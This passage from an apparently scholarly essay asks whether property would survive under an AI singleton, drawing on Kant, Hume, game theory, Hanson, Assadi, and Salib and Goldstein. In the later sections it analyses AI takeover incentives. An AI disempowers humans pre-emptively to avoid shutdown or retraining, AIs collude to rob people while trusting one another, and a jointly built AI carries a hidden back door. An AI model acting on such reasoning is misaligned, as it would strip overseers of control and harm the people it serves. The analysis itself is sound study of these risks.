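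This reverses the last step of the argument from power, on which people can own things only where nobody has effective worldwide enforcement. For Kant, ownership is only provisional without a worldwide authority, but control of the whole world would not be enough to make it conclusive. A dictator's will, like a superintelligence's, is still a single will, and being stronger than the farmer gives it no more authority than she has to bind everyone else. Kant wrote in §52 that citizens hold their property conclusively only in a pure republic, where the people make the laws through their representatives. Ownership could therefore become conclusive under a democratic world republic but would remain provisional under a world dictatorship.

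Kant would also deny that under a singleton only the singleton would own anything. He called the sovereign the supreme proprietor of the land, but he meant that it decides who owns what. He thought it should have no private estates. If it owned land alongside its subjects, no independent judge could settle their disputes with it, and it might expand its estates until everyone else was a serf.

Kant's view of taxes was close to Locke's. He thought the people should tax themselves through their deputies, although a state in imminent danger may force them to lend it money. He also allowed the state to take back the estates of the nobility and the church once public opinion no longer supported the purposes they served, provided it compensated the current holders. This resembles compulsory purchase, except that Kant thought these holders had only ever had a right to use the land.

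The farmer could not enforce any of these rules. Kant held that subjects may not compel the supreme power to perform any duty. They may complain about an unjust tax but may not resist, even when the abuse is unbearable, because anyone with the authority to judge the sovereign would be the sovereign instead. In practice, this leaves Kant's farmer about as exposed as Hobbes's, although Kant agreed with Locke that the ruler ought to tax only through the people's representatives.

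Kant did not recommend a world government as the way to conclusive ownership, because he thought that a union of states over too large an area could not govern or protect its members, and that war would return (§61). He proposed instead a voluntary congress of states, which they could dissolve at any time. *Perpetual Peace* contrasts the peace that despotism brings by weakening every power, "on the graveyard of freedom", with a peace that rests on a balance between vigorous competitors. A singleton can by definition control its domain, so Kant's worry about size has less force against it. Despotism is a more serious worry, though, because a perpetually stable singleton would not fail as he expected an overgrown union to.

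Conclusive ownership thus seems to require something Kant thought impracticable. Messina (2019), in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis*, argues that Kant's mature philosophy has this implication, and that in a world like ours all acquired rights are necessarily provisional. If so, the farmer's title is already provisional. A despotic singleton would not change that, though it might make the title far less secure.

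How much she would have then depends on what provisional ownership is worth, and Kant's readers disagree about that. Hasan, in *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right* (2020), thinks that people without a state wrong nobody by claiming land, but that their claims anticipate a condition in which individuals no longer decide such things alone. Hasan also rejects the view that these claims are rightful and merely lack security. *Property and the Will* presents Kantian ownership as essentially political, and possible only in a rightfully constituted state. Slenzok and Trzcionka, in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature* (2025), argue that provisional ownership is logically impossible, so Kant cannot use property to show that people have a duty to submit to a state. Kant himself thought it had some force, since he wrote that anyone who disturbs the first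 occupier of a piece of land wrongs that person.

### A right that nobody can enforce

Suppose Locke is right that the farmer has a natural right to her property, and a singleton takes her field anyway. No court will hear her case, and nobody is strong enough to get the field back. It may seem, then, that she has no right to the field at all.

Kant wrote that to say a creditor has a right to payment is to say that the creditor may compel the debtor to pay. But someone may be entitled to use force without being able to, and a debtor with a private army still owes the money. So the singleton's strength does not cancel the farmer's claim. Kant's separate view that nobody may compel a sovereign weakens the claim more, because it leaves the farmer with something like what he called equity, a right without an entitlement to compel. His example is a servant who agrees to a year's wages in coins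 that then lose much of their value. The servant has a fair complaint, but no judge can award more than the contract promised. Kant called equity "a dumb goddess" because she cannot be heard in court. A ruler may still grant claims of equity where his own rights are concerned, as when the Crown compensates people for losses they suffered in its service. The farmer could appeal to a singleton in the same way, but would succeed only if the singleton chose to listen.

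An unenforceable right would not let her borrow against the land, and it would lower the risk of seizure only if someone with power cared about it. But it would affect what other people ought to do. An official ordered to evict her would have a reason to refuse, and a neighbour would have a reason to turn down the field if the singleton offered it to him. A singleton that wanted to act rightly would have a reason to leave her alone or pay her. Even Hobbes thought that a sovereign who took land out of greed acted wickedly.

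## Property between the strong and the powerless: Hume's thought experiment

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought that property is a set of rules that people maintain because they are better off with them. He also thought that these rules do not apply between people and creatures too weak ever to hurt them. The strong would still have to treat such creatures kindly, but would not have to respect any claim they made to property. If he was right, a farmer living under an all-powerful singleton might have no property rights that the singleton could violate.

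### A convention without a promise

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume began with what people can take from one another. Nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and someone who injures a rival's body gains no use of it. But stolen grain feeds a thief as well as it would have fed its owner, and there is never enough grain for everyone. People also care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, so they will fight over such things unless something stops them.

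Hume's remedy was a convention in which each person leaves the others in possession of their goods, provided they do the same. Nobody has to propose or sign it. Two men rowing a boat pull together without promising each other anything, because it suits them both. Rules of possession develop more slowly, as people find that breaking them causes trouble, and Hume thought languages and money developed the same way.

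On this account, nobody has property before the convention exists. Hume wrote that people who talk of property without first explaining justice are guilty of "a very gross fallacy", a charge that would apply to Locke. He agreed with Hobbes that people invented the distinction between mine and thine, but thought they could do so without a sovereign. Panichas (1983), in *Hume's Theory of Property*, considers the difference between Hume and Hobbes smaller than Hume claimed, because people in Hobbes's contract also give up their claim to everything on condition that others do.

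A convention of this kind binds people only while it is useful. In *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described situations in which it would stop being useful, from unlimited abundance to a besieged city where everyone is starving. Survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever might save them, regardless of who owned it before. A good man who falls among ruffians, far from any law, may pick up the nearest sword, whoever owns it, because respecting the ruffians' property no longer makes him or anyone else safer.

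### Creatures who cannot resist

Hume then imagined a species living among human beings (§3.18). Its members can reason, but they are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment", however badly provoked. He thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could hold no property against their masters. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. He would not call such dealings society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

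Hume used "humanity" to mean a concern for the welfare of others that expects nothing in return. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, explains that it depends on sympathy, the capacity to pick up what others feel. Someone who sees one of the creatures suffering feels some of its distress and wants it to stop. It would therefore be inhumane for a master to beat the creatures for fun, but he would apparently do them no wrong by emptying their storehouse if he then fed them well.

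The argument from power reaches a similar conclusion by defining owning a thing as being able to keep it. Hume's reason was that a rule against robbing the creatures would do nothing for the people who had to obey it. He wrote that "no inconvenience ever results" from using a power so firmly established. He must have meant inconvenience to the strong, because the creatures would lose their winter's food. Earlier in the same section he had traced the whole merit of justice to its usefulness to the public. A rule protecting the storehouse would be useful to everyone who ate from it, and Hume could ignore this only because he had left the creatures out of the public.

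However, Hume denied the creatures property only against their "arbitrary lords". They could presumably still rob and injure one another, so they would have the usual reasons to maintain a convention of property among themselves. By the same reasoning, a farmer under an all-powerful singleton could own her field against her neighbours but not against the singleton, much as Hobbes's subjects hold property against one another but not against their sovereign.

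### Animals, colonised peoples and women

Hume thought human beings plainly stand in this relation to animals (§3.19). His other two examples are human. He wrote that Europeans' "great superiority" over "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them as with animals, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In many nations, he added, men had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property. He thought men acting together were strong enough to maintain this anywhere, but that women could usually break the alliance by charm and persuasion, and so come to share all the rights of society.

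Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads the phrase "tempted us to imagine" as Hume reporting a European opinion and leaving it open to criticism. Limongi also admits that Hume asserted European superiority in his own voice. If this reading is right, Hume did not excuse the conquest. But under his theory, the conquest was unjust only if the conquerors were wrong about how helpless their victims were. Had they been right, they would have been guilty of cruelty but not of theft.

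Baier (1980) argues in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume had women in mind throughout the passage. Hume's *Treatise* had defended conventions that demanded more chastity of women than of men, which raised the question of whether women were parties to those conventions. Hume's cheerful answer does not fit the law of his time. When a woman married in eighteenth-century England, her movable goods became her husband's. Hume wrote in the same section that the law supposes the friendship between spouses strong enough "to abolish all division of possessions", but in practice most of these possessions belonged to the husband.

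Elsewhere Hume told a story, which Limongi recounts, about Scythian women who caught all the men of their city drunk, chained them up and put out their eyes. Although the men were stronger, they were vulnerable when asleep or drunk. A singleton's subjects could not count on finding it similarly vulnerable.

### When attacking pays

The Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use to study how animals compete for food and territory, gives a rough measure of how much equality the convention needs. Two people meet over a resource worth 4 to either of them, and each can fight or hold back. If only one fights, that person gets the resource and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, they share it and get 2 each. If both fight, the winner gets the resource and the loser suffers an injury worth −10. Equals have an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 10 = −3 to each of them.

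Suppose nobody cares who had the resource first. The population settles when people fight in 40% of their encounters, because at that rate fighting and holding back both earn 1.2 on average. About one meeting in six ends in injury. Now suppose everyone follows the rule "owner fights, intruder yields". Nobody gets hurt, and a person who is the owner in half of their meetings earns 2 on average. The rule is stable without police because nobody can gain by breaking it alone. An intruder who attacks gets −3 instead of 0, and an owner who holds back gets 2 instead of 4.

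This is close to what Hume described, but the game also casts some doubt on his claim that property serves everyone, because a person who never owned anything would earn 0 under the rule and 1.2 without it. The reverse rule, under which intruders fight and owners yield, is just as stable in the game, although few people would sow wheat under it.

Now suppose the intruder wins a fight with probability *p*. The intruder's expected payoff from attacking an owner who resists is 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* exceeds 10/(4 + 10), or about 0.71. The owner's expected payoff from resisting is 4 − 14*p*.

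| Intruder's chance of winning | Value to the intruder of attacking an owner who resists | Value to the owner of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.6 | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| 0.71 | about 0 | about −6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −7.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | −8.6 |
| 1 | 4 | −10 |

The two sides do not have to be exactly equal. An intruder who would win six fights in ten still does better by respecting property, which fits Hume's phrase "a degree of equality". If the intruder's chance of winning is above 0.71, the intruder does best to attack whether or not the owner resists. An owner who knows this does best to yield, so only the reverse rule, under which owners yield to intruders, is stable. *The Circumstances of Justice* proposes a game-theoretic replacement for the conditions of justice usually attributed to Hume. It requires that the parties have more than one optimal convention open to them, so by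 that test too, justice would seem to lapse above 0.71.

At *p* = 1 the intruder is certain to gain 4, so the convention gives the intruder no reason to hold back. The owner can either give up the resource or lose it and be injured. Hume wrote of his creatures, "Whatever we covet, they must instantly resign."

The threshold also depends on what is at stake. If the resource were worth 40 and an injury still meant a loss of 10, attacking would be worthwhile once *p* exceeded 10/50, or 0.2, so even an intruder who would lose three fights in four would attack. A convention that rests on fear of injury protects things that are not worth a fight, such as a neighbour's field, much better than it protects a galaxy. But the game covers a single meeting, and leaves out the crops an owner might grow in later years and any concern the intruder has for the owner.

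### The objection to justice as mutual advantage

Barry's *Theories of Justice* distinguishes two accounts of justice. One holds that justice arises because everyone gains when everyone limits the pursuit of their own interests, while the other connects justice with impartiality. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Barry thinks Hume, and later the American philosopher John Rawls, tried arguments of both kinds.

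Critics of the mutual-advantage account use Hume's creatures against it. If justice is a bargain, it leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer and poses no threat, so the people who most need protection have the least claim to it. Yet robbing someone who cannot fight back seems clearly unjust, and perhaps worse than robbing an equal.

Barry also considered a case in which humans are the weak party because they meet a species with much more advanced technology. According to Zagorac, Barry thought Hume's position implied that justice would lapse at once, even among humans. The claim about justice among humans seems too strong, because people could still harm one another and would still gain from leaving one another's goods alone, unless the newcomers took so much that there were no goods left to respect. But Hume's reasoning does imply that we would have no claims of justice against the newcomers.

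Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, illustrates the objection with a real case. Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, has cerebral palsy and severe mental disabilities. She loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read. In theories that derive justice from a contract, the parties are "free, equal, and independent", in Locke's phrase, and roughly equal in power. They design the basic institutions for one another and consider needs like Sesha's only afterwards. Nussbaum considers Rawls's theory the strongest available and notes that he treats the parties as moral equals. But he also accepts Hume's account of the conditions for justice, and his parties seek mutual advantage.

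Nussbaum argues that defenders of the contract can't treat Sesha as an exception, because infants, many old people and anyone recovering from serious surgery also depend heavily on others, and so people are independent for only part of an ordinary life. She thinks people count the good of others as part of their own, and she cites the growing inclusion of disabled people in recent years as evidence that they "aim at justice for its own sake". This is encouraging about human rulers, but it gives little basis for predicting what a superintelligence would aim at.

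### How much protection humanity gives

Some of Hume's defenders deny that he held the view his critics attack. Hope (2010) argues, against both Barry and Nussbaum, that Hume did not build mutual advantage into the conditions for justice. Limongi thinks that self-interest explains why people first set up rules of property, but that Hume expected them to keep valuing the rules for the good of society. The rules can then come to cover more people. Hume wrote that the boundaries of justice widen as separate societies find it convenient to deal with one another (§3.21).

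Limongi adds that feelings pass between creatures who live together, so weaker creatures living among us could always make us feel their resentment to some degree, and the situation Hume imagined would never quite arise. But Hume was asking whether they could make us feel the *effects* of their resentment, and a twinge of sympathy is a mild effect. Limongi concedes that sympathy would not be enough to stop the strong from excluding the weak. It also can't restrain a ruler who has none, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have any.

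Another defence accepts that the creatures have no claims of justice and relies on the humanity of the strong to protect them. This is awkward for Hume, who wrote in his *Treatise* that benevolence to strangers is "too weak" to counteract the love of gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that, for this reason, he thought natural humanity could not fully account for justice and that people had to construct rules of property together. If benevolence cannot stop neighbours from robbing each other, it is unlikely to stop masters from robbing creatures who cannot resist.

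Kindness can be added to the game by supposing that attacking the owner causes the intruder distress, which lowers the value of an attack by *h*. Between equals this hardly matters, because attacking a resisting owner already has a value of −3. When the intruder is certain to win, an attack is worth 4 − *h*, so only distress greater than 4 prevents it. If the resource is worth 40, the distress must exceed 40. When power is most unequal, therefore, only kindness can deter an attack, and the kindness needed grows with the value of what the weak hold.

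Zagorac finds further gaps in the protection that humanity, in the sense of humane feeling, offers the weaker party. People feel for distant strangers but mostly help those close to them. Hume generally treated humanity as an admirable trait rather than a duty, though he thought the rich have a duty to share with the needy. Humanity also does not determine which of the weaker party's interests count, and it gives little protection to those that conflict with the interests of the strong. Gentle treatment also leaves the inequality in place.

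Humane treatment may also be paternalistic. Zagorac describes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster, and can move them to another planet where they would live just as well. The inhabitants understand the danger and refuse to go, but the travellers move them anyway, convinced that they are doing good. A humane singleton might likewise decide that farming is hard and dangerous, take the field, and give the farmer a warm flat and better food than she ever grew. She could complain that the singleton had misjudged what was good for her, but she could not say that the field was hers and that the singleton had no right to take it.

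### Who would be powerless under a singleton

Not every singleton would reduce its subjects to the position of Hume's creatures. Hume did not think that ordinary rulers, even absolute ones, did so. The Fraser Institute's *The Origins of Government and the Social Contract* quotes his remark that "Force is always on the side of the governed", because they far outnumber their rulers. Rulers therefore depend on opinion, meaning their subjects' belief that the government serves them or has a right to rule. In a democratic world republic, voters, officials and soldiers could still help and harm one another, and the officials would need the others' cooperation. All of them would have Hume's reasons to maintain rules of property, including rules that bind the government.

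A dictator with an obedient robotic army would come much closer to being one of Hume's arbitrary lords. A superintelligence might be further from society than those lords, who at least have equals with whom they keep rules of justice. Hume also imagined a human species in which each individual could survive and reproduce alone (§3.20), and concluded that "so solitary a being" would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. A superintelligence that could build and repair everything it needed would be much like such a being.

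If such a singleton took the farmer's field, Hume would have to say that it had at worst been unkind. Barry and Nussbaum could say that it had wronged her and owed her compensation. The difference would matter to a singleton that wanted to act justly, because it would have to decide what justice is. Its makers might influence its answer. If it saw justice as a bargain among those who can hurt one another, it would conclude that it had no duties of justice to anyone. People who expect to live under a singleton therefore have reason to hope that it accepts something like Barry's or Nussbaum's view, even if they think Hume was right about where human property came from.

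A singleton that accepted one of these views might still take the farmer's field. An impartial singleton would not favour whoever holds the land now. Nussbaum's approach concerns what people are able to do and be, and a singleton might secure that for the farmer somewhere else.

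## One supreme power or several: which better protects owners

A farmer who does not want to depend on a singleton's idea of justice might prefer a world with several great powers, none of which could do as it liked. Some writers think she would be worse off there, because rival powers would waste most of what they had on fighting and grabbing. Others think that powers that need property rules among themselves would also honor them for weaker owners, or would at least find it more profitable to trade with people than to rob them.

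### The cost of many armed owners

Yudkowsky argued for a singleton in "Singletons Rule OK", a blog post from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He described an "obviously abhorrent" future full of agents who could each physically attack any of the others. They would have to devote huge resources to defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights to sell off the universe to the highest bidder, they would also race to seize whatever was unclaimed, and most would degenerate into creatures that did little except spread.

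In a standard economic model of contests, the waste could be large. Suppose two equal rivals want an unclaimed valley worth 100, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of their total spending on the struggle. If one spends *x* and the other *y*, the first can expect a net gain of 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. When each rival maximizes its expected gain, each spends 25, so together they use up half the valley's value. With *n* equal rivals the total is 100(*n* − 1)/*n*, so ten rivals would spend 90 between them. A singleton that auctioned the valley would avoid nearly all of this waste and could spend the proceeds on something else.

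Yudkowsky's idea of a singleton included systems controlled by voters as well as dictators. One of his examples was a kind of galactic operating system with a root account (the account that can change anything on a computer) that 80% of the population could control by voting. Anyone who wanted to seize the farmer's field would need 80% of the votes. Later in the post he suggested a root account controlled by a simple majority, which would protect her less. He also allowed that something short of a singleton might be enough if it gave the future certain stable properties everywhere.

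His supreme authority would also extend to what people do with their own property. He pointed out that any future that bans slavery needs some way to restrict how agents use their own computing power, because an owner could keep captive minds on a private, well-defended machine. Under such an authority, owners would be safe from one another but would not have complete control of their own things. This departs less from ordinary ownership than it may sound, since Honoré's list already includes a duty not to use one's property to harm others.

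### The race for unclaimed stars

Yudkowsky took the idea of the race from his opponent, Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) modelled settlers spreading outward from a single origin. They travel between "oases", such as stars, which lie far apart in nearly empty space. A colony grows at an oasis for a while, then turns its resources into "seeds", craft that can start new colonies, and launches them at oases further out. Hanson assumed that nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied oases, since the speed of light limits how fast an enforcer could get there. The first seed to land therefore gets the oasis.

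Suppose a colony has *R* units of resources to use on seeds, each seed takes *C* units, and one seed in *A* survives the flight. The colony can launch *R*/*C* seeds, and on average *R*/(*CA*) of them arrive. Colonists can raise the number that arrive by growing for longer before they launch or by making shorter hops, but both slow them down. If more than one seed per colony regularly got through at the front, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little further without dying out, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. So the front ends up moving at the highest speed at which *R*/(*CA*) is still at least one. At that speed, on average only one seed from each colony at the front survives to found another, however many the colony launches.

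Small differences in speed are enough for this. Suppose most settlers advance at 10% of the speed of light because they stop to build pleasant cities, while a few skip the cities and advance at 11%. After 100,000 years the few are 1,000 light years ahead, and they reach every new oasis first. The front fills up with the descendants of the fastest settlers, even if nobody becomes greedier along the way.

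Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in the race would have little use for resources that cannot support rapid growth, which might include most starlight and most of the mass of stars. Slower settlers could use those resources later.

The model is also about things that nobody owns yet. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumed that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, though long-distance weapons might still destroy it. If that is right, settlers without a ruler would be fairly secure in what they already held, and most of the waste would come from the race to claim the rest. This weakens Yudkowsky's point about the resources spent on defence but not his point about the race. It offers the farmer little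 reassurance, though, because much of the settlers' safety comes from distance and her neighbours live nearby.

A singleton could stop the race only if it acted early. While growth and innovation continue at home, a later and more advanced expedition can overrun colonists who break the rules. Once technology stops improving, nobody behind the front can catch up, so threats from home do little to deter colonists. Hanson allowed that a strong central government could control the pace of settlement, but it would have to make every colonist enforce the rules on its neighbours and descendants for a very long time, such as a million years.

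He claimed only that there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, adds that the model depends on settlers travelling in short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. Settlers who could travel very far in one flight would go through few generations, so competition might shape their behaviour much less. The race is a real possibility, but it is a weak basis for claiming that property *needs* a singleton.

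### Hanson's preference for law

Hanson did not conclude from his model that the world should have a single ruler. In his replies to Yudkowsky in the AI-Foom debate, he accepted that people might want a singleton if they could choose what sort they got, but he was wary of the "total war" that creating one might require. If a project announced that it was building an AI to take over the world, everyone else would take this as a declaration of war, and if the AI then turned out weaker than its makers expected, the conflict could do serious harm. Yudkowsky was comparing a world that already has a singleton with one that never gets one, but owners would also have to live through the transition.

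Hanson preferred to keep any competitor from getting too far ahead. Earlier in the debate he had listed things that narrow the gap between winners and losers, including information leaks, shared technical standards, antitrust rules, and firms that own large shares in one another. In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether robots and people share a law that keeps the peace and lets everyone trade. The farmer loses nothing from her neighbour's strange beliefs if he stays off her field.

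Such a law would need enough parties willing to act against anyone who broke it, but not a sovereign above them all, which Hobbes thought property required. Very capable robots would also need a reason to keep obeying a law that protects people much weaker than themselves.

### Each afraid of being next

Assadi offers such a reason, and he illustrates it with Alaska. Leaving out federal property, he puts the state's total wealth at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war over it. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main thing holding them back is that robbing a whole state would destroy trust in property everywhere. People would stop working and investing for fear of being next, and the robbers would find little to buy with what they had taken. He also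 cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin gave up the policy within a few years. (A world war and a civil war had done much of the damage, so this case is less clear than Assadi would like.)

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to, as drivers do when they all keep to one side of the road. If AIs could earn wages and own things, they would come to depend on this arrangement too, whether or not they liked people, feared them or traded with them. Even after machines had taken over all work, people could live off their investments, because robbing them would weaken a rule that the AIs relied on among themselves.

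Hume argued that powerless creatures would have no property because they could do nothing to their masters. Assadi instead considers what the masters could do to one another.

A rough calculation shows how much fear of being robbed next would stop AIs from robbing people. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth, and several equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs rob the people and split the proceeds equally, each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). But the robbery also creates a chance *r* that each AI will later lose everything in the same way. Robbery raises each AI's expected wealth only if (1 − *r*)/(1 − *h*) is greater than 1, so *r* must be smaller than *h*. If people own 1% of all wealth, an added risk of just over 1% is enough to protect them. If they own half, the AIs gain by robbing them unless each AI thinks its own added risk is at least 50%. The number of AIs makes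 no difference as long as there are at least two.

The calculation leaves out the fall in work and investment that Assadi expects, which would give people some further protection. Still, it suggests that fear of being next would protect a modest human holding much better than it would protect a claim to most of the galaxies.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to trade

Assadi's argument requires several AIs that are wary of one another. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look for safety in the relation between AIs and people instead. They model it as a game between two players, humanity and AIs. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has reason to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to disempower people first.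 Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and go about its own business. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 2,000 in total, although peace would have given them 6,000. The exact figures don't matter, but their order rests on assumptions about war: a successful attacker gains resources that the loser would have used, attacking uses up resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war destroys more when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein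 also limit the model to moderately powerful AIs, which would have some chance of defeating humanity but could not be sure of it.

A peace treaty would not help the two sides, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. A legal promise not to delete AIs does not reliably help either. In one version of the game, it leaves an obedient AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500, and the AI then prefers obeying to fighting. But if a one-sided attack had been worth only 3,999 to begin with, there would be too little to satisfy both sides. The AI would still need more than 1,000 to stay peaceful, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

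Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, such a trade is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does, but a side that takes without giving gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If courts make a side that cheats pay damages, both sides get 2 when only one cheats, so each does better to perform. AIs need the other two rights because a contract is of little use to an AI if anyone may seize its earnings or destroy it.

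A single trade is worth only 3, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

This sum leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the traders are patient. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a year, traders who discounted the future by more than 0.06% a year would prefer attacking to peace, however long the peace lasted. With one trade a day, they could discount it by nearly 20% a year and still prefer peace.

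Each side must also trust the other. Once peace is worth more than an attack, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The table shows how much the two sides could suspect each other before peace broke down, using the payoffs above without discounting and assuming that any attack would come at the start.

| Trades each side expects | Value of peace to each side | Peace is the better choice if the chance of an attack is below |
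|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

At 1,667 trades, then, almost any doubt would lead to war. Salib and Goldstein value legal rights partly because granting them would signal to AIs that people intend to trade.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every job gains by leaving some jobs to others. They imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and does everything better than people. If it is short of computer chips, steering repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes, so it gains by paying people to look after its servers. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve, because they need energy to live. Nobody knows whether chips or energy would run short.

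### Property for AIs but not for us

Assadi assumes that AIs could not rob people without endangering their own property. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares deny this on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn does not conclude that the man is a thief. AIs might likewise take our belongings, respect one another's, and still trust one another. They might not even have to judge one another by past behaviour if they could inspect each other's minds or build a new AI together that they all trusted. People could not join such deals, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

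Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city that legally belongs to its mice. Everyone strong enough to uphold the mice's title would gain by ignoring it, so the arrangement is unstable. They think a human claim to most of the Earth would be just as unstable, and that AIs could respect it only by engaging in "a joint hallucination". The rough calculation above partly supports them. Because the mice own most of the city, a resident would leave their property alone only if he thought it more likely than not that he would be robbed next.

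Assadi answers the objection behind the mice, though he does not discuss them. Following the researcher Katja Grace, he holds that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that we can't talk to them. Ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes if we could explain what we wanted, and AIs can talk to us. He also doubts that AIs would coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree when they cannot prove their strength without giving away secrets, or cannot bind their future selves. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party to a jointly built AI might hide a back door in it. Finally, he observes that organisations of very different sophistication coexist. Amazon does not take the stock of a man who sells ice cream on the beach, even though he has nothing like its lawyers or software.

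The ice-cream seller is a poor example for a world of several powers, because the police and courts that protect him are stronger than Amazon. Alaska is a better one, since the states that might rob it could also change the law that protects it. But Assadi's own account of the Cherokee suggests that robbers can take one group's property and still respect property among themselves. When Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokee and removed them from their land in the 1830s, he writes, other tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously, and the wars that followed became more costly. Those costs arose in dealings with other tribes, while white Americans went on buying land from one another.

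If AIs were all much alike, a rule that only AIs can own things would be easy for them to state and follow. But if some were far weaker than others, or expected more capable successors to overtake them, they would have reason to fear a precedent for robbing whoever had fallen behind. Assadi expects something like the second case, with many kinds of AI gradually joining mixed organisations. He contrasts this with nineteenth-century Tasmania, where Europeans suddenly met a long-isolated people with whom they shared no legal system, and took everything. He adds that denying AIs any rights would sharpen the divide between them and people by giving AIs a common grievance, and that slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people.

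On balance, Assadi gives a plausible reason for AIs to spare people's property in a gradual and mixed transition, but the reason is too weak to protect people who owned most of the world.

### When only one power is left

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI outgrows everyone else. In the calculation above, *r* then falls to zero, so robbery is profitable whenever people own anything the singleton wants. The usual explanation of how one AI would get so far ahead is a runaway burst of self-improvement in AI software, and in early 2026 he put the chance of that at 5–10%. But a singleton could also form in other ways, including by agreement among the AIs.

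Half of Salib and Goldstein's argument also fails, because a power that can win a war without losses or risk has no reason to avoid one. They acknowledge that cooperation between humans and AIs becomes impossible at the limit of AI power. Yudkowsky made the same point in the 2008 debate. He imagined an unfriendly AI that alone had advanced nanotechnology, and assigned it a payoff of 10 for sharing the technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe.

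Comparative advantage might survive, because it does not depend on anyone's ability to fight. A singleton short of chips could still gain from human work, but it would not have to pay for it, since it could compel the work or take back the wages. Those gains would give it a reason to keep people alive and fit, and to let them keep their earnings if that made them work better, but no reason to respect the farmer's title unless it wanted what she grew.

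Hanson's law among many agents lasts because enough of them would act together against any one that broke it. Under a singleton it would lose these enforcers, since by definition no coalition can threaten a singleton.

The case for a singleton does not weaken in this way, but a singleton would offer owners less than it may seem to. It would end the spending on defence against rivals, and it could replace the race for the stars with an orderly sale. That would protect the farmer from everyone except the singleton, which might still take what she had, and she might not be able to afford to bid for anything else. Yudkowsky argued that some possible minds, given the chance to rule, would not kill people, starve them or run their lives. He wanted people to build one of those rather than rely on the singleton's position to make it behave well.

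All these losses depend on a single party making the singleton's decisions. Bostrom's definition also covers a world republic, or a federation of AIs with no outside rival. The members of such a singleton could still fear being the next to lose their property, need one another's work, and unite against a member who broke the law. The farmer would lose the protection these checks provide if one party came to make all the decisions. That could happen without a war, for example if the AIs built a joint successor to act for all of them, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest they might.

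## Why rulers who could seize property often do not

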